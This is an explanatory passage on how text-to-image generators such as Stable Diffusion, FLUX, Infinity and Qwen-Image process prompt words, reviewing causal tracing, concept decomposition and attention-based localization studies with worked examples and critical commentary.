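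*Schrödinger's Bat* (White and Cotterell, 2022) suggests that this happens because the encoder represents an ambiguous word as a sum of its senses and nothing in the denoising process forces a choice between them. A program that translates "a bat" into French has to choose one French word, and its later words depend on that choice. A denoising network only estimates noise, so both senses can influence every step. DALL-E 2's internals weren't public, so White and Cotterell used Stable Diffusion, which also has a CLIP text encoder. CLIP was trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

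### Adding "dog" to "lake"

They first checked whether the generator can draw two things from one summed encoding. They encoded "dog" and "lake" as separate prompts, averaged the results, and gave the generator the average:

$$0.5 \cdot \text{CLIP}(\text{"dog"}) + 0.5 \cdot \text{CLIP}(\text{"lake"}).$$

They did this for nine pairs of words, with 30 images per pair. Both objects appeared in 41.5% of the images, only the first in 35.2%, only the second in 20%, and neither in 3.3%. "Cat" and "tree" produced both objects most often, in 22 of 30 images, and "bear" and "hat" least often, in 5. When the generator received only one word of a pair, the other object never appeared.

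Part of the reason may be how cross-attention computes values. The generator multiplies a token's text vector by a matrix to get its value vector, so the value for an average of two words is the average of their values. White and Cotterell suggest that the two words' vectors are also nearly perpendicular, so neither interferes much with the other. This fits the results for similar concepts. "Cat" plus "dog" gave a hybrid animal, and "a completely black cat" plus "a completely white cat" gave one cat that was both black and white.

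The 41.5% figure covers only pairs that White and Cotterell had already seen produce both objects. It shows that a generator can draw two objects from one summed encoding, but it doesn't measure how often this works for words picked at random.

### Steering "bat" toward one sense

To find the senses inside the vector for "bat", White and Cotterell wrote sets of three matching sentences, such as "a bat in a box", "a fruit bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a store". They wrote five to eight sets per word and took the encoder's output at the position of the ambiguous word in each sentence.

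They then estimated a vector $v_1$ for the animal sense. They compared the animal sentences with their ambiguous counterparts and found the three or four directions along which the two differed most. They averaged the animal vectors' components along these directions, subtracted any part that pointed along the baseball sentences' vectors, and scaled the result to the greatest strength found in any animal example. They repeated the procedure with the roles reversed to get $v_2$ for the sports sense.

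To push a word's vector $v$ toward the sports sense, they computed

$$\tilde v = v - \text{proj}_U(v) + \frac{\lVert v_2\rVert}{\lVert v_2'\rVert}\,v_2', \qquad v_2' = v_2 - \frac{v_2\cdot v_1}{v_1\cdot v_1}\,v_1.$$

Here $U$ is the plane that contains both sense vectors, and $\text{proj}_U(v)$ is the part of $v$ that lies in that plane. The formula removes this part from $v$, then adds the sports sense minus its overlap with the animal sense.

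Suppose the vectors have three entries, with $v_1$ = (1, 0, 0) for the animal, $v_2$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the sports meaning, and $v$ = (0.9, 0.5, 2). Removing the part of $v$ in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves (0, 0, 2). The sports vector without its animal portion is (0, 0.8, 0), and stretching it back to the original length of $v_2$ gives (0, 1, 0). Adding this to (0, 0, 2) gives the edited vector, (0, 1, 2). Its component along the animal direction has fallen from 0.9 to 0, while the third entry, which represents everything else about the word and its sentence, is still 2.

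White and Cotterell tested the edit on six words (bass, bat, crane, glasses, seal and trunk) in 14 prompts, again with 30 images per condition. Their counts add up as follows:

| Vector for the ambiguous word | Sense 1 only | Sense 2 only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 212 | 169 | 26 | 13 |
| Edited toward sense 1 | 369 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| Edited toward sense 2 | 24 | 359 | 19 | 18 |

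The intended sense appeared alone in 88% and 85% of the edited images, compared with 50% and 40% of the unedited ones. The edit could also bring out a sense that had never appeared alone. The unedited prompt "a seal on an envelope" produced the marine animal alone 25 times and never produced a wax seal alone, despite the word "envelope". After the edit, a wax seal appeared alone 21 times.

This is good evidence that the two directions control which object appears. It's weaker evidence that the original vector was a sum of two senses, because the edit removes both senses and then adds one at full strength, which could work whatever the vector held before. White and Cotterell also found that vectors from ambiguous sentences usually had negative dot products with both sense directions, whereas a plain sum of two senses would normally have positive ones. An offset shared by all the vectors could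 explain this, so the result neither supports nor refutes their idea.

The unedited images are better evidence for a mixture. The prompt "a bass" produced 16 instruments and 14 fish from identical text vectors, so the vector allowed either sense and the random starting noise determined which appeared. But the unedited images usually showed only one sense, and just 6% showed both, although White and Cotterell had picked prompts known to produce both senses or to vary between them. The edits reduced this share only slightly. For "a bat", which had produced only animals, the edit toward the sports sense even created 8 images with both.

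### Ambiguous words, polysemantic neurons and "superposition"

Ambiguity is a property of words and polysemanticity is a property of neurons, and either can occur without the other. An encoder could represent "bat" with one neuron that responds only to flying animals and another that responds only to sports equipment. "Penguin" has only one common meaning, but the neurons that respond to it may also respond to other things.

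White and Cotterell also use "superposition" differently from its technical meaning. They mean that two senses are added together in one vector, by analogy with Schrödinger's cat, which is both alive and dead until someone opens the box. The technical term applies only when there are more features than dimensions. Two senses need only two dimensions, and a text vector has hundreds.

White and Cotterell do use the technical idea once, to explain why DALL-E 2 draws double meanings more often than smaller generators. A small model may drop an unlikely sense because it lacks the capacity to represent it, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues dropped their less important features. Alternatively, White and Cotterell suggest, Stable Diffusion works on compressed latents and may learn to discard the second sense during denoising.

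### Sweet peppers, made from "pepper" and "fingers"

If word vectors add up, it might be possible to list a concept's ingredients. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, tried this with Conceptor, a method that rewrites a concept as a weighted sum of other words:

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

Each $w_i$ is a word's embedding, the fixed vector that the encoder looks up before it processes the prompt. So Conceptor mixes embeddings at the encoder's input, while White and Cotterell changed the encoder's output.

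To decompose "sweet peppers", Conceptor first has Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw 100 images of them. It adds noise to these images and asks the generator to estimate the noise from the prompt "a photo of a ...", with the mixture filling the gap. A small network $f$ computes each word's weight from its embedding, and only this network changes during training. The candidates are the 5,000 vocabulary entries that CLIP rates closest to the images. Training minimizes

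$$L = L_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.001\,\bigl(1 - \cos(w^*, w^*_N)\bigr),$$

where $w^*_N$ is the mixture of all the candidates and $w^*$ contains only the 50 with the largest weights. The second term rewards mixtures in which the top 50 words do nearly all the work.

For a single picture, Conceptor then removes words from the mixture one at a time and redraws the picture from the same starting noise. A word stays out if the new picture is nearly identical to the old one, as measured by CLIP. For one picture of sweet peppers, only "pepper" and "fingers" remained. According to Chefer and colleagues, the surface came from the pepper and the shape from the fingers. For a picture of a snake, the remaining words were "gecko" and "twisted".

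Conceptor also found double meanings that White and Cotterell's object counts would have missed. In a picture of a construction crane, lowering the weight of "stork" changed the crane's structure, although no bird was visible.

The mixtures reproduce the original images well. Over 188 concepts, the FID between the mixtures' images and the originals was 9.8 (lower is closer). The best competing method scored 18.2, and two batches of images generated from the original words scored 7.1 against each other. Chefer and colleagues showed people images of eight concepts with three candidate descriptions each. They preferred Conceptor's list of words in 70% of 160 responses and an automatically written caption in 27%.

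Reproducing the images doesn't prove that the generator combines peppers and fingers when it reads "sweet peppers". There are far more candidate words than entries in a vector, so many mixtures give the same vector. Chefer and colleagues repeated the procedure with new images and a new random start. About 8 of the top 10 words recurred for concrete concepts and about 7 for abstract ones, but only 51–58% of the full 50 did. They attribute this stability to the structure of $f$ and the second term of the loss, so it comes partly from the method.

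The mixture also differs from the concept's own word. When noise was added to new images, the mixture helped the generator estimate that noise better than the original word did. A vector optimized without any restriction to words did better still. The mixture's advantage over the original word is a bad sign if the aim is to explain what the generator does with "sweet peppers".

Conceptor's interventions have the same limit, because they only test how changing the mixture affects pictures generated from it. To show that the generator uses finger shapes for the ordinary prompt "sweet peppers", an experiment would have to find the "fingers" contribution in the activations that prompt produces, remove it, and check that the peppers change. So Conceptor's output is best read as a recipe that reproduces the images, though it does show that the generator can turn "fingers" into part of a pepper.

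Even within a mixture, a word's effect depends on the other words. By itself, "link" makes Stable Diffusion draw Link, the video game character, but in the mixture for "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides.

### Meaning at the end marker and in the padding

The encoder puts information about a concept at other positions in the prompt as well as at the concept's own word. CLIP processes the prompt from left to right, so the marker that ends the prompt is the first position with access to every word. Its vector is also the one that CLIP's training compares with the picture.

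Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, tested how much information the end marker holds by replacing every other text vector with one from an empty prompt. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, fell only from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL and from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2. In a similar test on SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of SDXL, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, found that 62% of pictures generated from the end marker alone matched the prompt, compared with 73% from the whole prompt.

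White and Cotterell edited only the ambiguous word, so the end marker still summarized the original sentence. This may be why some of their edits failed.

Programs also pad short prompts to a fixed length with meaningless tokens, up to 77 positions in SDXL and 512 in FLUX. Toker and colleagues generated images from the padding alone and from the words alone, using 500 prompts and six generators. In Stable Diffusion 2 and 3, SDXL and FLUX, whose text encoders stayed fixed while the generator trained, the encoder's output for the padding contained almost no information about the prompt.

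The other two generators had encoders that were trained along with the image model, and their padding carried information. In the one that uses the language model LLaMA as its encoder, images generated from the padding matched the prompts better than images generated from the words. The information decreased with distance from the words, with CLIP scores of 0.30 for the first fifth of the padding, 0.23 for the second and 0.17 for the third.

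In FLUX, the padding picks up information later, during joint attention. Toker and colleagues measured this by replacing the words' vectors with neutral ones before every attention block at every denoising step. Images generated with only the padding left intact had a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for neutral vectors alone. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the image had a cozy style but didn't match the rest of the prompt well. Toker and colleagues suggest that FLUX uses the padding positions as scratch space for visual details.

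The tokens that make up a word can carry very different amounts of information. FLUX's main text encoder, T5, splits "pelican" into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an". Kaplan and colleagues found that FLUX can draw a pelican from the vector for "lic" alone, but not from the other two. Of the words and fixed expressions they tested, 89% had at least one token that was sufficient by itself. Removing the insufficient tokens reduced the share of pictures that failed to match their prompts from 16.5% to 13%.

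A word's vector can also take on meaning from other words in the prompt. In about 11% of 15,950 pairs of words or expressions, the vector for one produced an image that also showed the other, though it didn't when encoded alone. For example, the vector for "pool" in "a pool by a table" produces an image of a pool table.

Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts in which a person would have no doubt about the meaning but a generator did go wrong, such as "bats fly around a baseball stadium". In 93% of cases the ambiguous word's vector produced the wrong sense by itself, so the mistake had already happened in the encoder. They then replaced that vector with one encoded from a short phrase such as "bats fly", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged:

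| Generator | Wrong sense, original vector | Wrong sense, replaced vector |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell | 94% | 14% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 79% | 20% |

The rates in the first column are high because the researchers kept only prompts that had caused a misreading. On the same prompts, Google's Nano-Banana went wrong 26% of the time, as measured by whether a neutral change of context fixed the picture. Here the context leads the encoder to settle on the wrong sense, whereas in the problem White and Cotterell described, the encoder left both senses open.

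### What gets lost on the way through the encoder

The encoder can also weaken a concept that the prompt states plainly. Stable Diffusion 3 generates a painted Mona Lisa for "Knitted Mona Lisa" and a round Earth for "Octagon-shaped Earth". Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, argue that the encoder's earlier layers hold the unusual attribute but the final output suppresses it.

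Part of their argument is mathematical. The encoder computes its final output $c_f$ from an earlier layer's output $c_h$, so $c_f$ can't contain more information about the prompt $Y$:

$$I(Y; c_h) \ge I(Y; c_f).$$

This is true of any network that processes its input in sequence, and it allows the two sides to be equal. So it doesn't prove that the encoder loses anything, and the claim that it does depends on their experiment.

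They added back a little of the earlier output, using $c_f + 0.2\,c_h$ during the first denoising steps and $c_f$ alone once the layout had settled. They chose the encoder's first block because early layers worked better than middle ones for these prompts. They wrote 504 prompts that contradict the usual look of planets, landmarks and artworks, and used another model to estimate the probability that each picture fits its prompt.

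For Stable Diffusion 3, the average rose from 0.625 to 0.707, and the category that gained most rose from 0.525 to 0.716. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has only a CLIP encoder, improved less, from 0.596 to 0.621. On a set of more ordinary prompts, Stable Diffusion 3's score barely changed, from 0.866 to 0.871.

These gains are consistent with the encoder either losing the attribute or only weakening it. Won and colleagues find that early layers keep the individual words distinct, while later layers blend them into the meaning of the sentence. "Knitted" might therefore still be present in the final output, but too weakly to override what the generator associates with the Mona Lisa. Adding the early layer would then strengthen the word rather than restore it.

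Kaplan and colleagues have evidence that the generator often fails to use information present in the encoder's output. When FLUX left out an object that the prompt named, they had T5 describe the object from that output. The description was accurate in 67% of these cases, so the generator, not the encoder, was responsible for those omissions. For a missing tuba, T5 described a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece. The test covered whole objects, though, and an attribute such as "knitted" may be easier to lose.

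Newer generators handle such prompts better, but not perfectly. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 0.819 on the prompts of Won and colleagues, well above the improved Stable Diffusion 3. But its "Pentagon-shaped Moon" was an arbitrary five-sided figure, and its "Paisley-patterned Pyramids of Giza" had paisley across the whole picture. Outside researchers can't inspect its activations, so they can't tell whether these mistakes begin in the text encoder or later.

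## Tracing a prompt word through the layers of Stable Diffusion and later generators

The generator's layers turn the encoder's text vectors into a picture. Anyone with a copy of the model can test which layers matter for a given word. The standard method is causal tracing, also called activation patching. Researchers corrupt the word's representation so that the generator stops drawing what the word describes, then restore one internal component at a time and check whether the missing content returns.

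Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Earlier researchers had used it on a language model and traced facts to a few neighboring MLP layers in the middle of the network. If Stable Diffusion worked the same way, a few layers would account for most of what it can draw.

### Damaging a word and repairing one layer

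For the prompt "a penguin on a glacier", causal tracing takes three runs:

- In the clean run, the generator draws the picture as usual, and the researcher saves the activations of every layer at every denoising step.
- In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embedding of "penguin" before the encoder processes it. The picture might then show a glacier with no penguin.
- In the restored run, the prompt is still corrupted, but the researcher overwrites one layer's activations with the saved ones at every step.

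If the penguin returns, that layer's activations are enough to restore it, even though every other layer still receives the damaged word. Basu and colleagues call such a layer a causal state.

Stable Diffusion normally runs its network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two noise estimates. This technique is classifier-free guidance. Basu and colleagues use the restored network for both estimates:

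$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{restored}}(z_t, c, t) + \alpha\bigl(\epsilon_{\text{restored}}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\text{restored}}(z_t, t)\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the encoded prompt and $\alpha$ sets how much to exaggerate.

The effect of restoring layer $a$ is the change in the CLIP score between picture and caption:

$$\text{effect}(a) = \bigl|\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}(a)}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\bigr|.$$

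Suppose the corrupted picture scores 0.20. If restoring one layer raises the score to 0.29, that layer has an effect of 0.09. If restoring another raises it to 0.21, that layer has an effect of 0.01. The corrupted picture is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues compared the restored scores directly.

The researchers set a cutoff score by having people look at restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute and mark the ones that fit the caption. The cutoff was the lowest average score among the layers that worked for all ten prompts. A layer just below it may therefore contribute nearly as much as one just above it.

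They then traced 168 captions about objects (such as "a photo of a vase in a room"), 560 about artistic styles, 560 about colors and 56 about actions. They also wrote captions about viewpoint and the number of objects, but set them aside because Stable Diffusion often gets viewpoint and number wrong even with an undamaged prompt.

### Many layers in the U-Net can restore an object

Basu and colleagues divide the U-Net into 70 layers. Besides cross-attention and MLP layers, these include self-attention layers, which pass information between image positions, and ResNet layers, which combine each position with its neighbors.

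They found causal states throughout the U-Net, with more of them in the half that enlarges the grid. The states also differed by attribute, as these examples show:

| Attribute | One layer that restored it |
|---|---|
| Objects | A ResNet layer in the shrinking half |
| Color | An MLP layer in the shrinking half |
| Action | The cross-attention layer in the middle |
| Style | The first self-attention layer |

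Of the four attributes, the first self-attention layer restored only style, and the middle cross-attention layer restored only action. Most cross-attention layers restored none, which is surprising at first because the prompt enters the U-Net only through cross-attention.

In a further test, Basu and colleagues restored a ResNet layer in the shrinking half of the network and replaced all the text with noise at every cross-attention layer after it. The right objects still appeared in the examples they show. The activations at that layer already contained enough information about the object for the rest of the network to draw it without the prompt.

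At every step, the test overwrites a whole grid of activations with one from a run in which the object was already taking shape, so it copies more than knowledge about a word. In the usual implementation of this U-Net, a ResNet layer's output also includes the activations that entered it, while an attention layer's output is only what that layer adds. Restoring a ResNet layer therefore probably restores what many earlier layers added too, which gives ResNet layers an advantage in the comparison. Causal tracing is good evidence about which activations carry an object through the network, but much weaker evidence about which weights produce it.

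### A single spot in the text encoder

In the text encoder, by contrast, only one state brought back the picture. For all four attributes, it was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject, such as "Gogh" in "Van Gogh". Basu and colleagues found this by restoring one layer at one token position at a time across the encoder's 12 blocks, each of which has a self-attention layer and an MLP layer. They found the same state in the larger CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1.

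CLIP processes text from left to right, so the last token of a name is the first position with access to the whole name. Repairing the name in an early layer also lets the remaining layers pass it on to later positions, which may be why repairs in later layers failed. The information need not stay at the name's last token. Toker and colleagues found that the marker at the end of the prompt alone can preserve much of a picture's content.

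Basu and colleagues tested the location by editing it. The layer's last step multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and they replaced the old matrix $W'$ with the one that minimizes

$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W'\rVert^2.$$

Here $k_i$ is the matrix's input for a caption they wanted to change, $v_i$ is the output they wanted instead, and $\lambda$ penalizes departures from the old matrix. If there is only one caption and its $k$ has length 1, the solution satisfies

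$$Wk = \frac{\lambda W'k + v}{\lambda + 1}.$$

The output for the edited name is then a weighted average of the old output and the desired one. Any input perpendicular to $k$ gives exactly the same output as before, so the edit doesn't affect sufficiently different names.

The edit takes less than a second. Basu and colleagues found that it removed styles and objects when applied to the first self-attention layer, but failed on each of the other 11. They also removed the styles of 50 artists at once, which lowered the CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

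But the edited concepts could still appear when the prompt didn't name them. After the researchers removed Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry night painting" bypassed the edit because it shares no words with the artist's name. When they redirected "Eiffel Tower" to the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in pictures for prompts about the scenery of Paris. The U-Net could still draw Van Gogh's style and the Eiffel Tower, so the edit had only cut the connection from the name. The name passes through the single state in the encoder on its way to the picture, but what the Eiffel Tower looks like must be represented elsewhere.

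### The single spot is missing in SDXL and DeepFloyd

A year later, much of the same team repeated the tracing on more generators in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024). The single state in the text encoder did not generalize:

| Generator | Text encoder | Single state in the encoder? | Causal states in the U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
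| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | One CLIP encoder | Yes | Densely spread |
| SDXL | Two CLIP-type encoders | No | About 5% of layers |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | No | No strong one |

A single state seems to arise only when a generator uses one CLIP encoder by itself. In SDXL, a repair in one encoder may fail because the other encoder's output is still damaged. T5 doesn't process text only from left to right, so the tokens after a name can contain part of the information about it, and no single position has the same special role.

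DeepFloyd can draw a dog in a forest, so its U-Net must represent dogs somehow, even though causal tracing finds no single layer that restores the dog. Causal tracing only tests whether restoring one layer is enough. If drawing a dog depends on ten layers together, restoring any one of them will fail, and the map will be blank.

### Giving a few layers a different prompt

The 2024 paper therefore proposes a different test, called LocoGen. It changes the prompt in a few cross-attention layers and leaves it intact in the rest, whereas the earlier test damaged the prompt everywhere and repaired one layer. To find the layers that control Van Gogh's style, the researchers give most of the network the prompt "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and a small group of layers a prompt for only a painting. If the house loses the style, those layers control it.

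The number of possible groups grows quickly, so LocoGen tries only groups of adjacent layers. A network with $M$ cross-attention layers has $M - m + 1$ adjacent groups of size $m$. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 such layers, so only 15 of its 120 possible pairs are adjacent. SDXL has 70, so only 68 of its 54,740 possible triples are adjacent. The method starts with small groups and increases the size until a group changes the CLIP score by more than a set threshold.

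For each attribute, a group of two to five layers was enough. This table gives the first layer of each group, where "facts" are things like who the British monarch is:

| Generator | Objects | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 15 | 45 | 45 |

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the swap and found that the attribute had changed in about 93% of cases. DeepFloyd is again the exception, because the layers that control an attribute vary with the prompt. "The British Monarch" is controlled from layer 6 and "The President of the United States" from layer 12, although both are facts about who holds an office.

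OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion with further training on pictures from another generator, Midjourney. The locations have the same layer numbers in both models, so Basu and colleagues conclude that they depend more on the architecture than on the training data. But OpenJourney started from Stable Diffusion's trained weights, which could explain the match just as well. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has different locations despite its similar U-Net, and Basu and colleagues attribute this to its different text encoder.

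LocoGen seems to contradict the earlier tracing, in which most cross-attention layers restored nothing. The two results are compatible because one experiment repairs layers and the other disrupts them. Suppose only two layers, A and B, read the word "penguin":

| How the layers combine | Repair A alone | Disrupt A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | Penguin returns | Penguin stays |
| Both layers are necessary | Penguin stays missing | Penguin disappears |

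A prompt word's effect on the image may depend on only two layers, A and B. If either layer is enough to produce the effect, disrupting them one at a time makes both look unimportant. Repairing them one at a time has the same result when both are necessary. A researcher who ran only one kind of experiment could therefore conclude that no layer matters.

LocoGen reduces this problem by changing several layers together, but it would miss two cooperating layers that are far apart. It also treats a whole layer as one unit, so it can't distinguish the neurons that matter for Van Gogh from those that matter for houses.

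### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

A prompt word is harder to trace in newer generators. In FLUX.2, text and image tokens share one attention operation in every block. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) points out that there is therefore no single layer where text and image interact.

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025), Zarei, Basu and colleagues adapted the approach to this design. They used attention to estimate how much a concept's tokens contribute to the image in each block. They then gave the highest-ranking blocks a neutral prompt and checked whether the concept disappeared. This needs far fewer test images than swapping the prompt in every possible group of blocks, because the attention scores come from ordinary runs of the generator.

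The experiments covered six categories of concept in PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, FLUX, which has 57, and SANA. In FLUX, animals were spread over more blocks than landmarks, so a penguin is probably harder to remove through a few blocks than the Eiffel Tower. Some artistic styles still appeared after the swap, so blocks other than the highest-scoring ones could also supply them.

Backup routes of this kind seem to be common in transformers. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports strong redundancy among the blocks that process text. In its examples, requested lettering such as "hello world" still appeared in the pictures whichever individual block was tested.

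In FLUX.1, text can also affect the image through a route that attention scores don't measure. *SHIFT* (2026) describes how a CLIP encoder supplies one vector for the whole prompt, which the generator combines with the noise level to adjust the scaling inside its blocks. The prompt could influence the image's style this way even if attention contributed nothing.

### LoCo: a map of layers, scales and positions

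The most detailed map so far is for Infinity, the coarse-to-fine generator. It comes from LoCo, a method Jiang and colleagues developed in 2026, which scores every combination of layer, scale and image position. They built it because mapping layers alone, an approach they had borrowed from work on diffusion models, was imprecise for this kind of generator.

An attention layer runs several copies of the attention operation side by side, called heads. For one position $p$ at layer $\ell$ and scale $s$, the attention-contribution score is

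$$\text{Score}_{\ell,s,p} = \left\lVert \left[\sum_{j\in I} a^{1}_{p,j}\,v^{1}_{j}\,;\ \dots\ ;\ \sum_{j\in I} a^{H}_{p,j}\,v^{H}_{j}\right]\right\rVert_2.$$

$I$ is the set of tokens that make up the concept, $a^{h}_{p,j}$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to token $j$, and $v^{h}_{j}$ is that token's value vector. The semicolons mean that the $H$ results are joined end to end into one vector, and the score is that vector's length.

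Suppose there are two attention heads and the concept is the single token "penguin". The first head gives the token 0.5 of its attention, and the token's value vector there is (3, 4), so the contribution is (1.5, 2). The second head gives it 0.1, and the value vector is (0, 10), so the contribution is (0, 1). Joining these gives (1.5, 2, 0, 1), and the score is the length of this vector, about 2.7. If the value vectors were tiny, the score would be close to 0 even at a position that gave "penguin" all its attention, because the token would add almost nothing to the picture.

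Jiang and colleagues average the score over many prompts about the same concept:

$$L_{\ell,s,p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Score}_{\ell,s,p}(\text{prompt}_i).$$

This reduces the influence of any one scene. They wrote prompts for 1,467 concepts in ten categories, including animals, places and artists, and paired each concept with a neutral substitute. For "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", the neutral version is "a person walking in a snowy forest". To test a map, they swap in the neutral version at the highest-scoring 5% of sites, as in their violence test. If the map is right, Batman should disappear from the image without the forest changing.

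They compared this choice of sites with two others, using 500 prompts. The numbers are CLIP scores for Infinity:

| Sites changed | Match with the concept | Match with the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

Changing the highest-scoring sites weakened the concept most and left the background almost untouched. Random sites are a better comparison than the lowest-scoring sites, where the word contributes almost nothing to begin with. In Tencent's image generator HunyuanImage-3.0, changing random sites lowered the background score from 0.320 to 0.271, while changing the highest-scoring sites lowered it only to 0.318.

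It's odd that using the neutral prompt at random sites would damage the background so much in this comparison, since that prompt describes the same background as the original. Jiang and colleagues also report the same concept score, 0.185, for a model they retrained at the selected sites, so it isn't clear whether the table's results come from swapped text or retrained weights. In their violence test, swapping the text did make pictures for unrelated captions worse.

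To check the attention scores, the researchers also tested every combination of layer and scale directly. Intervening at the best combination lowered the concept score by 0.102, compared with 0.099 for the sites that LoCo selected. At least in Infinity, then, attention predicts well where an intervention will work.

The maps are also stable. Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of sites as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. For the same concept, the overlap averaged about 90% between different random starts and 84% between different prompts. For different concepts it was about 4%, only slightly more than the roughly 2.6% expected if each set were a random 5% of sites.

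Penguins and glaciers could share no sites and still depend on the same layer, and even the same neurons, because a layer applies the same weights at every position. This could happen if penguins usually stand in the middle of the picture and glaciers fill the top.

The sites are also concentrated in time. According to Jiang and colleagues, 94.7% of the concept signal that they intercept is in the first two scales, when the picture is too coarse to show detail. The later scales add the feathers and the beak, apparently with little further information from the word.

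Jiang and colleagues chose the 5% figure because it balanced removing the concept against preserving the picture, so it doesn't measure how much of the network a concept needs. They acknowledge that concepts probably differ in how many sites they require, and that closely related concepts may share sites.

### The heads that read a word may not draw it

These attention maps show where the generator takes in a word, but other layers may turn that word into a shape. *TexTailor* (2026) reports evidence of this in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. Removing one of the last blocks damaged the picture considerably, while cutting off only the text in late blocks did much less damage. The late blocks are therefore necessary for the image but need little from the prompt.

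Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-Image, an open generator from Alibaba, in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*. Its text encoder is a chat model, so the program wraps each prompt in the formatting of a conversation. Five formatting tokens stay attached to the end of the prompt when it enters the generator. For the prompt "An apple", about 23% of the attention from image positions goes to these five tokens and only 2% to the two words.

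The formatting tokens contain almost nothing about the apple when they leave the encoder. Li and colleagues averaged them over 100 prompts, then replaced the real ones with that average in 40 other prompts. The resulting pictures were usually almost identical to the originals, with a median similarity of 0.99.

To find out which of Qwen-Image's 1,440 attention heads determine which object appears, they ran "An apple" and "A banana" side by side and copied the queries, keys and values of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. When they started with the heads that attend *least* to the prompt's words, copying about 18% of the heads was enough to produce a banana. When they started with the heads that attend most to the words, the picture drifted toward a generic portrait of a person, which is what Qwen-Image draws for an empty prompt, instead of becoming a banana.

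These heads were concentrated at the two ends of the network:

| Blocks | Heads in the group | Effect of copying only these heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 89 | Apple becomes a banana |
| 11–50 | 96 | Almost no change |
| 51–60 | 85 | Apple becomes a distorted banana |

Li and colleagues then blocked attention routes to see how the information travels. The apple remained intact when the formatting tokens could not attend to the prompt. Stopping them from attending to the image in the first two layers destroyed the apple, but doing so in only the first layer had little effect. They infer that information about the word enters the image positions in the first layer, and that the formatting tokens pick it up from the image in the second. Later layers can then read the object from the formatting tokens instead of from the word.

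The copying experiment used a fast version of the model running a single denoising step, and its evidence is example pictures rather than a success rate over many prompts. Li and colleagues report consistent examples from FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo. Copying the heads that attend most to the prompt did disrupt the apple, so they overstate their result when they call those heads causally inert.

Still, Qwen-Image works almost as well without many of these heads after the early steps. Li and colleagues switched off 288 of them for the last 80% of the steps, and accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Switching off 288 random heads instead lowered it to 51.3%. Li and colleagues kept the heads on for the first 20% of the steps because the object's identity is decided then, so the heads may well matter at that stage.

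This is compatible with LoCo's success in Infinity. In both generators the word matters most near the beginning, and intervening there can keep the object out of the image. An attention map can therefore show where to intervene on "penguin", even if it doesn't reliably show which later layers compute the penguin's appearance.

Li and colleagues also tried changing only the text side of Qwen-Image. They replaced the queries, keys and values of all the prompt's words with those from the banana run, block by block, and then did the same for the formatting tokens. Neither replacement produced a banana, even when it covered every block. The banana appeared only when they also copied activations from the image positions, which had held part of the object's identity since the first block.

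## The search for a small set of neurons per subject

A layer or an attention head contains many neurons, so even when one matters for "penguin", the image of the penguin may depend on all of those neurons or only a few. Several research groups have looked for such small sets, and some found very small ones that change the image in a predictable way. The first clear results came from an older kind of generator.

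### Tree units in a GAN

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a list of random numbers into a picture in a single pass, without a prompt or denoising steps. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied GANs that each draw one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. In the paper, a "unit" is one channel of a layer. A unit is the same neuron repeated at every position of a grid, so its values form a coarse map of the picture.

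To check whether a unit corresponds to trees, they enlarged its map to the size of the picture and marked the area where the unit was strongly active. They compared this with the area that a separate recognition network labeled as trees:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

Two regions of equal size that share half their area have an IoU ("intersection over union") of 1/3. One unit in a dining-room GAN had an IoU of 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in color, shape and viewpoint. But 31 of the 512 units in the same layer matched tables or parts of tables, and in a living-room GAN, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

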